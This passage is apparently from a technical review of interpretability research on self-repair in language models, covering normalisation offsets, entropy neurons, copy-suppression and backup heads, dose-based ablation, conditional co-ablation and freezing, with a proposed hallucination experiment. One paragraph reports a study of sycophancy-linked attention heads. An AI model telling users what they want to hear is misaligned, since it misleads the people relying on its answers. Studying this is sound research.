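In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four newer models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons with a large influence on the verdict, and replaced their activations with those from the opposite statement. Of the 81 later directions examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and most of those opposed it. The margin in favour of the right verdict still fell by between 53% and 57%. Spoofing by the swapped activation may explain part of that fall, but the result shows that compensation does not always hide the influence of even a single neuron.

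Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly cancel each other's outputs even without ablation. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The next layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so some of what looks like a response to ablation in these models may be correction that happens anyway. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

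### Reading a small effect

A component can therefore have a small total effect even if the intact model uses it. The three name-movers write the answer into the output, yet removing all of them reduced the margin by only 5% to 11%. McGrath and colleagues add that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its loss. If so, ranking components by ablation alone would tend to underrate the most important ones.

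Ablation is still informative because compensation was usually partial. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often enough for finding circuits, where researchers only need to separate the few components with very large effects from the many with almost none. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later components restore 70% of it, the remaining 0.3 is still easy to distinguish from a typical head's 0.01.

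Ablation is less reliable for comparing components whose effects are closer in size, because the network may compensate for them to different degrees. Suppose one head has an effect of 1 and another has an effect of 0.4, and the network restores 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Ablation would then measure effects of 0.2 and 0.32, reversing their order. Rushing and Nanda also note that compensation may be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and this may apply to a hallucination study that uses one kind of trivia question.

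These experiments tracked the right name, the right verdict, a fact the model knew, or the token that actually came next. None measured compensation for a component that was pushing the model towards a false answer. Backup components might preserve a false answer in the same way. But the later layers might have been restoring support for the correct answer specifically, in which case removing a component that causes hallucination could have a larger effect than its direct contribution suggests.

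## Which parts of the network compensate, and are they already active?

To predict whether later components would preserve a false answer after an ablation, as they do a true one, we need to know which components respond and what they respond to. Some compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from any attention head or neuron. This step divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits.

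### A smaller divisor

Suppose an experimenter ablates one head and holds every later head and neuron at its original output. Let r be the final residual stream, S its divisor, and w the weights that produce one token's logit. Leaving aside a constant, the logit is w·r/S. The ablation adds some vector d to the stream and changes the divisor to S′, so

new logit = w·(r + d)/S′ = (S/S′) × (w·r/S + w·d/S)

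The two terms in the last bracket are the old logit and the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15, and ablating the head removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% fall in the divisor offsets 58% of the head's direct effect.

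The divisor tends to fall because a head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream. Substituting an output from unrelated text seldom lengthens it again. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell (S/S′ > 1) on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation.

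They also ablated a head in the last layer of the same model, where only the normalisation could respond. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Their rough estimate of a 30% offset from normalisation is an average over many layers. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed.

How much this matters depends on what a study measures. The same formula holds for a margin between two tokens, with the margin in place of the logit. With a margin of 2 and the same ablation, the first term is only 0.04 and the margin falls by 0.47. The ablation then looks 6% repaired instead of 58%. Rearranged, the formula is

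new margin = (S/S′) × (margin + change in direct effect)

S/S′ is always positive, so the final normalisation cannot change which of the two tokens scores higher. This compensation therefore cannot change a study's count of false answers at that token if the model always outputs its top token. It can still change how often false answers appear when the model samples its output. Each layer also normalises its own input, and a changed divisor there can alter what the layer computes.

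### Neurons that work through the divisor

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied a group of them in the last layer, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but these point in directions that the final matrix nearly erases. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream. Writing in these directions lengthens the stream vector and raises the divisor, which shrinks all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability they share. Raising the divisor by a quarter reduces the logits to 3.2 and 1.6 and the first token's share to 83%, without changing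 the order of the tokens.

A study that measures only direct effects will therefore underestimate the effect of these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 with their means, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For the random neurons, the model's loss changed by about the same amount either way. For some of the entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed most of the effect on loss.

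One of the six neurons hedges GPT-2's predictions, making them slightly worse when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The researchers also gave GPT-2 passages that repeat the same 100 tokens, which makes the model very confident the second time the tokens appear. Capping this neuron at its average activation from the first appearance reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

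The neuron also responds to induction heads, the attention heads that detect and continue repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the most influential one, the neuron's activation fell substantially. This suggests another way the network could compensate, since ablating a head that makes the model confident may also weaken the neuron that was reducing that confidence.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing normalisation. They replaced the divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each replacement. Ablating each of three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version's predictions were also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with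 2.86 for the original.

Retraining accounts for part of the change, because the neurons also mattered less in a control model that had the same amount of retraining but kept its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues also suspect that losing the entropy neurons does not explain all of the overconfidence.

The same models show how much a fixed divisor can distort a direct effect. Baroni and colleagues calculated the direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 small in two ways. The usual calculation keeps the old divisor, while the other subtracts the head's output from the final stream and recomputes the divisor. The average discrepancy was 49% of the recomputed effect, and it was zero in the model without normalisation.

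An entropy neuron might change how confidently a model gives a false answer without changing which answer it gives, so counting false answers could miss the neuron's effect completely.

### Components that stop opposing the answer

Other compensation comes from components that were offsetting the ablated one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the first, the second stops subtracting 0.7. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has started adding to the token's logit. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is a partial version of the erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

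"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traced self-repair to single neurons. When one late head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron in the final feed-forward layer that compensated most on each token usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the top compensating neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

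The neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Holding one fixed list of neurons at their original values would therefore block only part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40% of the layer's neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

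Attention heads can do something similar. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained most of what one head in GPT-2 small does, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour a second "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

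To check this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these steps. The steps alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The head lowered the logit of almost any token it attended to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

On the indirect object task, the name-movers raise the right name and this head lowers it. When the name-movers are gone, there is less to suppress. To apportion the compensation, McDougall and colleagues calculated

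share = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of the same change over all later components

Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which hardly opposed the right name before the ablation and supported it afterwards. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism from the suppressing heads.

Copy suppression depends on which token the earlier layers favour, whether or not that token is correct. If a component causes a hallucination by copying the wrong name from the prompt, ablating it should also reduce the suppression of that name. The ablation would then understate the component's contribution to the false answer.

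### Every ablation as a dose

In both anti-erasure and copy suppression, the opposition exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. On their account, the compensating components in the intact model already respond to the component that is later ablated, and the ablation only reveals this response.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, intact and ablated. A component that switches on when a signal disappears and one that responds in proportion to the signal may look the same in both. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component has activation a(x) on the presented prompt and a(x′) on its partner, let

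m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Replacing the activation with any value v is then a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. In the earlier example, a learned feature had a value of 6 on a hallucinated answer and 4 on a faithful one. Starting from the hallucinated answer, m is 5 and Δ is −2.

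| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated donor | 6 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Faithful donor | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Zero ablation takes the feature five times as far from the midpoint as a real faithful answer does. On the faithful answer, Δ is +2 and zeroing the feature is a dose of +5, which pushes that answer further from the hallucinated one. An experimenter who zeroes the feature on both kinds of answer therefore makes opposite interventions.

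Mean ablation is safer, but not on every pair. Because the formula divides by Δ, a small mismatch can produce a large dose when the pair's activations are nearly equal. In the true-or-false task, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. For one name-mover head in GPT-2, the median dose was close to 0, but 40% of pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to 1.

### Opposition in the intact model

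For each later direction r, Ahmad and colleagues set the upstream neurons to a dose and measured how much r was supporting the right verdict. They did this by swapping r's activation for the value it would take on the partner prompt at the matching dose, and recording how far the margin fell. A negative result means that r was opposing the right verdict. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

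E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes when the upstream signal is at its midpoint, and γ is how strongly r responds to the signal. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens, while one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For one neuron near the end of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The fitted line gives these contributions:

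| Dose to the upstream neurons | Neuron's contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.79 |
| 0 | −0.39 |
| −1 | about 0 |

Setting the upstream neurons to their midpoint raises this neuron's contribution by 0.4, but at that setting it still pushes the network away from the correct verdict. Researchers who recorded only the rise might call the neuron a backup.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

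The law applies only between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the responses flatten, and only ten of the 68 directions still followed their lines below −1. In the feature example, the law would apply to the mean and both donors, but not to zero ablation.

Within the range, the test supports a gradual response more than an exactly linear one, because interpolating between neighbouring measured points predicted the half doses better than the fitted line did. The test also averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs, so a component that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, could still produce a smooth average. This objection is weaker for directions that oppose the right verdict in the intact model, since a component that had not yet switched on would have no effect there.

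Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights make words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie" more or less likely, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other parts of the network.

They also tested their account on the indirect object task in GPT-2, using heads that other researchers had chosen. They varied the signal from two of the three name-movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times the next largest. Five of the other six were heads that those researchers list as backups.

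### Two different figures for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could explain their results. A smaller divisor would enlarge every later contribution in proportion, but it could not turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. Many counterweights did change from opposing to supporting at some dose, including doses beyond −1. The researchers then measured the divisor in three of the models and calculated that it could account for at most 4.5% of the change in one prominent counterweight from each.

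This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is the share of an ablated head's direct effect that normalisation offsets. The 4.5% is the share of the change in a later neuron's contribution that normalisation could explain.

Both can describe the same ablation. In the earlier example, S/S′ was 1.02 and normalisation offset 58% of the head's direct effect on a logit of 15. Suppose a later neuron's contribution to that logit also rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The smaller divisor accounts for only 0.002 of that rise, or 2%.

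The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the opposite signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream and can lengthen it at large doses. They advise holding the divisor fixed in any version of their experiment that deletes the upstream signal.

### Are some backups dormant?

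*Conditional Co-Ablation* instead describes self-repair as a process in which removing the name-movers activates dormant backups, which then carry the behaviour. Averaged over the eight backups, the direct contribution described earlier rises from about 0.07 to 0.21. The paper also reports that the backups are easier to identify when normalisation is held fixed, so their response is not just a change of scale.

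The paper compares only the intact model with the ablated one, and those two values fit either account. Suppose that removing the name-movers corresponds to a dose of 0. At a dose of +½, the average would be 0.14 if the heads responded proportionally, but still 0.07 if they switched on only when most of the signal had gone.

The measurements in GPT-2 suggest that most of the backups tested respond gradually, but two heads listed as backups had slopes indistinguishable from zero. These two may not respond to the name-movers, or they may respond only when all three name-movers are removed. The experiment did not test the second possibility because it left the third name-mover in place.

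The word "counterweight" can also mislead, because it describes the slope of a head's contribution, not its sign in the intact model. A head that already supports the right name a little, and supports it more as the name-movers weaken, is a counterweight under the affine law even though it never opposes the right name. "Partly active backup" would describe that head equally well, and would also fit the four backups that already behave much like name-movers in the intact model.

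Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that does nothing until an ablation activates it. There is good evidence that many compensators are already active, but no comparable evidence that all of them are.

The difference matters for studies that suppress a component only partly. If the response is proportional, halving a component's signal causes half as much compensation as removing it, so the measured effect is distorted by the same proportion. If backups switch on only after a large loss, a small intervention could avoid triggering them.

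### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other without any ablation in five model families, which include all four models in the verdict experiments. This extends the evidence for opposition without ablation from a single true-or-false task to ordinary text.

To test whether one layer causes the next to respond, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of what was missing, most clearly in the early layers. In an ablation study, this would look like self-repair. They caution that such extreme settings put the model in states it does not normally reach, and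 that another mechanism may be responsible.

The cancellation is selective. The researchers estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. In pairs where the second layer opposed the first, many responses were near −1, meaning the second layer cancelled the change almost completely. Others were near +0.5, meaning it reinforced the change. In other pairs, most responses were near 0.

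Ablating a direction of the first kind may have little effect because the next layer would have removed it anyway. This is erasure, not self-repair, and the direction really does contribute little to the answer.

These results concern the direction of each layer's output, not its effect on an answer, so they do not show how much of the model's behaviour the response preserves. They also cannot explain the name-mover results, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern.

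### Why would a network compensate?

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which adds to the evidence from Chinchilla that compensation does not require dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may work against one form of compensation, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include dropout and neither shows cancellation between adjacent layers.

Instruction training does not seem to be the cause either, since Ahmad and colleagues saw the same counterweights in the base models, which had not yet had any. In OLMo 7B, cancellation between adjacent layers was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

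Some compensation may be a by-product of how a network normally works. The part due to normalisation follows from arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models had a mechanism for repair. They suspect that other cases are also side effects of putting the network in a state it never reaches on real text.

Copy suppression and entropy neurons fit this explanation. Both reduce overconfidence in ordinary use, and a network could learn them for that reason alone. Ablating a confident component would then weaken their restraint on the remaining components. But McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why models form copy-suppression heads.

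Patrawala and colleagues offer a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, which they have not tested. When a layer processes the "202" in "1,808,202", it might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer, with more information from the surrounding tokens, would cancel the wrong ones.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the broader iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction and that many layers each reduce its remaining error. If several heads can make the same correction, the first one makes it and the later ones don't need to. When an experimenter removes the first head, the signal that triggers the correction stays in the stream, and a later head responds to it.

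Some of their evidence supports this. When they gave the backup heads the stream the name-movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. They also found that some heads write less strongly when an experimenter adds a head's own output to its input.

Other evidence counts against it as a general explanation. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous token, are not backed up in this way. Some tasks also need several specialised heads to work in sequence, and later layers could not easily repeat that sequence.

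The explanations predict different effects on hallucination. If later layers mainly reduce error, removing the source of a false answer should help the model produce the right one, provided those layers have the information they need. If they mainly counteract whatever signal is strong, removing that source also partly reduces how much they suppress the false answer, so the model may still give it.

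## How can hidden backup components be found?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name-movers by removing all three name-movers together, after they had worked out what those heads do. A researcher who ablates only one component at a time might miss both groups, because a backup can compensate when the main component is removed, and removing the backup may have little effect while the main component still works.

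### Why single ablations miss both

Suppose that a primary component P and a backup B can each produce a false answer without the other. Let p be 1 when P is in place and 0 when an experimenter has ablated it, and define b in the same way for B. The false answer's logit minus the right answer's is

margin = 4 × (p + b − p × b) − 2

A third component, N, has no influence on the output.

| Removed | Margin | Change |
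|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| P | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 0 |
| P and N | 2 | 0 |
| P and B | −2 | −4 |

In single ablations, all three components look irrelevant. The model switches to the right answer only when P and B are both gone.

Real cases are less extreme. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one of GPT-2's name-mover heads in two ways. Replacing the head's normal output with its output from a prompt with unrelated names lowered the right name's margin by 0.294. Copying its normal output into a run on the unrelated prompt raised the margin by 2.575. The difference of 2.281 is an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on the rest of the network.

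Testing every combination of components is impractical. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. Mueller points out that the search is easier if one component is already known, since a researcher can ablate it and see what else starts to matter. When two components are both active and either is enough to produce the behavior, it is not clear where to start.

### Restoring components instead of removing them

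One way to find backup components is to restore activity instead of removing it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of connection, the "adder", to the "and" and "or" circuits described earlier. Each component in an adder contributes its own share, so both removing and restoring components one at a time will find it. A component that only restoring finds therefore belongs to an "or" circuit. The two tests need comparable cut-offs, or some adders will be misclassified.

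In GPT-2, restoring components revealed backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the four backups most like name-movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal. But restoration ranked heads that detect the repeated name as low as 139th, because their output is useless unless other heads are also working. Restoration also does not show which component a backup would replace.

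### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong and colleagues, asks which components become more important once a particular set has been removed. The analyst supplies this primary set, S, and the method then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a batch of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how far the logits move.
3. Restore the candidates, ablate all of S together, and record the new logits.
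4. Keep S ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of each candidate's effect in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

In symbols, the score for a candidate u is

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token's logit. E is the variance of these changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token and averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the variance is correctly zero. E can be calculated without specifying the right answer.

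If the two answers in the example are the only tokens, the intact model gives the false answer a probability of 88%. Ablating B has no effect while P is present but changes the margin by 4 once P is gone, so B's score is 0.88 × 0.12 × 4², or about 1.7. N scores zero, as would any component whose ablation has the same effect with or without P.

The method needs about two runs per candidate. On one GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

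### Dormant backups and interactions

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the example, B and N can have the same activation, and ablating either alone doesn't change the output. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a component's activation, is also zero for both. B's gradient is 4 × (1 − p), which is zero while P is present. Any score computed from these three measurements therefore gives B and N the same value.

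The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not that real backups are like this. It also leaves open whether comparing components with one another in the intact model could reveal a backup.

A second result explains what the growth score captures. Measuring effects as falls in the margin, the interaction between two components is

interaction(P, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing P − effect of removing B

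In the example, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. A larger group's interaction is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the interactions of all smaller groups within it. Removing S changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all interactions that include the candidate and at least one member of S. With three name-movers, there are seven such interactions. Conditional co-ablation measures their sum without measuring each one separately, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

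Two components interact positively if removing either makes the other matter more, as with substitutes, and negatively if it makes the other matter less, as when one head depends on another's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs in which one head supplies information about the repeated name and the other steers attention away from it, and all 36 interacted negatively. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar division among ten GPT-2 heads under mean ablation. Name-movers were mostly redundant with one another, while the strongest cooperation was between heads with different roles.

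### How well does it find known backups?

The main test used the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as the primary set. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head (0.5 is chance).

| Ranking of the 141 remaining heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
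| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name-movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement over single ablation comes from comparing the two states. But the last two rows show that some measurements of the intact model can also detect these backups. One compares heads with the name-movers, and the other uses knowledge of what a name-mover does. A researcher studying hallucination would rarely have such knowledge of the components being tested.

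A high ROC-AUC is also easier to achieve than a shortlist with few false positives when only eight of 141 heads are backups. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads by growth, and six were among the top 20.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name-movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Growth identified the five heads in this set with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

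The documented list of backups may be imperfect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name-movers, the effects of three of the four backups most like name-movers changed by at most 0.02. Another listed backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

The result depends on which heads the analyst removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these trios instead of the name-movers gave an average score of about 0.40, so general damage of the same size does not expose the backups.

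### Do the selected heads complete the circuit?

A circuit may explain the intact model but fail to predict what happens when part of the circuit is removed. To measure this, Gong and colleagues set all heads outside the circuit to their means, then removed the name-movers. They defined incompleteness as the difference between the resulting fall in the margin and the fall in the full model. Incompleteness was 0.47 without the backups, 0.24 after adding the top eight heads by growth, and 0.50 after adding random heads instead.

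However, ranking heads by the size of their effects after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effects, and adding the top eight reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18. Only one of those eight was a documented backup, so reproducing the size of the model's response does not show that a circuit contains the right components.

Joint removals also gave less decisive evidence than the ROC-AUC. Removing the name-movers and documented backups together lowered the margin by 1.30. Replacing the documented backups with the eight heads with the most growth gave margins that differed from the margin after that removal by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads.

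### Freezing the response

An experimenter can test whether a component compensates by ablating the primary set while freezing the suspected component, which means holding it at its output from the intact run. The frozen component still makes its original contribution but cannot respond to the ablation. Ablating it instead would remove both the contribution and the response.

In the three-node example from the start, the margin falls by 2 when B can respond and by 4 when B is frozen, so the compensation is 2. For one candidate u, the formula is

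repair(u) = margin with S removed − margin with S removed and u frozen

The Pythia results described earlier came from freezing the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads together. Gupta and colleagues also froze the backups alone, to separate the two sources of compensation. In the 410-million-parameter model, this lowered the margin by only 0.078, compared with 0.728 when both groups were frozen, so the copy-suppression heads accounted for most of the compensation. The backups mattered more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where freezing them alone lowered the margin by 1.316, about two-thirds of the way from the unfrozen result to the result with both groups frozen.

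Freezing can also reveal responses that a sum of direct contributions hides. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct contributions of all the responding attention heads rose by a net 0.07, but freezing 34 of them deepened the fall by about 0.30. These figures can differ because the net rise includes heads that responded harmfully, and because freezing a head also changes what later components receive. As controls, Gupta and colleagues froze heads that had barely responded, and replaced original outputs with identical copies to check that the procedure itself had no effect.

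A large drop in the margin after freezing heads does not prove that those heads are backups. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads with the most growth, the margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But it fell by 1.36 when they froze the eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score, and none of those was a documented backup. Freezing can also lower the margin by keeping a suppressing head from reducing its suppression, or by adding a head's original output to a residual stream where it no longer fits.

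They also used freezing to test growth beyond the documented backups, with four primary sets and three prompt formats for each. Heads with more growth tended to repair more in 11 of the 12 cases. The average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, so growth only weakly predicts how much a given head compensates.

Finally, they tested eight other models on repeated text. After removing each model's four strongest induction heads, they removed ten more, chosen by growth or at random. The heads chosen by growth did more damage than the random ones in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B. In three of the eight, plain single ablation chose more damaging heads than growth did. None of these models has a documented list of backups to check against.

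### What the method costs

The analyst has to know at least part of the primary set already. The ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with a single name-mover as the primary set. Adding unrelated heads to the three name-movers was worse, reducing the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. A small set supported by strong evidence is therefore safer than a long list of candidates.

Removing many components together can also put the network in a state where their effects are poor evidence of how it normally works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 of GPT-2's heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating just the 26 heads in the circuit. The other heads helped the model while the circuit was working but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. A component that becomes important after a removal might therefore be responding to the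 damage in a way unrelated to the lost function.

Growth in a backup's output does not show whether the backup was inactive beforehand or, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, was already acting as a counterweight. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name-movers in steps of a quarter, and the size of the backups' output rose almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value. This suggests that backups respond gradually rather than switching on suddenly, although an average over eight heads could hide a few that do switch on suddenly.

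### A design for hallucination-linked components

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It reports that ablating pairs of sycophancy-linked heads revealed one group of three that work together and another group of three that can substitute for one another. Two heads in the second group had large effects when ablated alone, so redundancy does not always hide a component.

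The same approach could test a set of neurons whose suppression appears to leave hallucinations unchanged. What follows is a design for such an experiment, not a result:

1. Select the primary set on one group of questions, and use separate groups for scoring candidates and for the final test. Include questions the model answers correctly.
2. At the first token where the false and right answers differ, measure the false answer's logit minus the right answer's. For a question about an invented medicine, an expression of uncertainty could stand in for the right answer.
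3. Remove the set and rank the other components by growth, with the same replacement values before and after the removal. Repeat with a second kind of replacement.
4. On the final questions, remove the set with the top candidates free to respond, and again with them frozen.
5. Remove the set and the candidates together, and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects.
6. Repeat everything with random primary sets matched for depth and damage, and check how much each removal harms correct answers and unrelated text.

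Testing every neuron separately would take about 22,000 runs of the prompt batch for the final feed-forward layer of Llama-7B alone. An experimenter could instead start with attention heads and blocks of neurons, then divide the blocks that show growth.

The growth score would also need a sign to show which answer a candidate supports, because it measures only how much the candidate's effect increases. After the set is removed, a component that sustains the false answer and one that has begun to support the right answer could both rank highly. Ablating the first would reduce the false answer's lead, while ablating the second would increase it.

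Suppose the false answer's lead hardly changes when the candidates are free to respond, but falls when they are frozen. The candidates may have replaced support the set was providing, or they may have been cancelling the set's output all along, as in the erasure example. Measuring the candidates' contributions in the intact model would help distinguish these explanations.

If the lead does not change in either condition, backups among the frozen candidates cannot explain the null result, but other backups might. If the lead falls only when the set and candidates are removed together, and falls just as far with matched random sets, general damage is the more likely explanation.

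Freezing also works only until the altered model writes a different token. After that, positions no longer correspond to those in the original run, so there are no matching outputs to hold fixed. The experimenter would have to measure compensation at the first differing token, then check separately, without freezing, whether removing the components together reduces false statements in complete answers.

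## When does an intervention make an unimportant component look important?

An intervention can make an unimportant component look important when the replacement value itself affects later parts of the network, changing the output even though the component carried nothing relevant. This is the opposite of the error caused by compensation, which can hide a component that matters.

Call the earlier component that outputs 10 on every prompt A, and suppose that a later neuron computes

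activation = max(0, 8 − A)

The neuron is inactive on every natural input, so it never influences the model's answers. Setting A to zero raises the neuron's activation to 8. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the false answer's lead over the right one, the lead grows by 4, and A looks like a strong protection against hallucination. Setting A to 9 instead would not have changed the lead.

This is the downstream breakage mentioned earlier, and it falls under what Li and Janson call spoofing, since the later layers are responding to a state they never met in training. The change an experimenter measures is a sum:

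change in margin = lost contribution + compensation + breakage

As in the larger Pythia models, compensation and breakage can partly cancel, so the total alone does not show how large either was.

### Natural values in an unnatural combination

Taking the replacement value from another input does not rule out breakage. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric proof. Suppose that on natural inputs the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). An experimenter copies the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second, which produces (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

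√(r² + r²) = √2 × r ≈ 1.41r

Each value is natural, but the pair lies outside the circle. The same problem arises for any region unless every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes avoids the problem. Neurons that tend to rise and fall together do not fill such a box. The proof shows that some pairs of inputs will produce values outside the region, but not that most will, or that leaving the region does any harm.

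Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in Llama models for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
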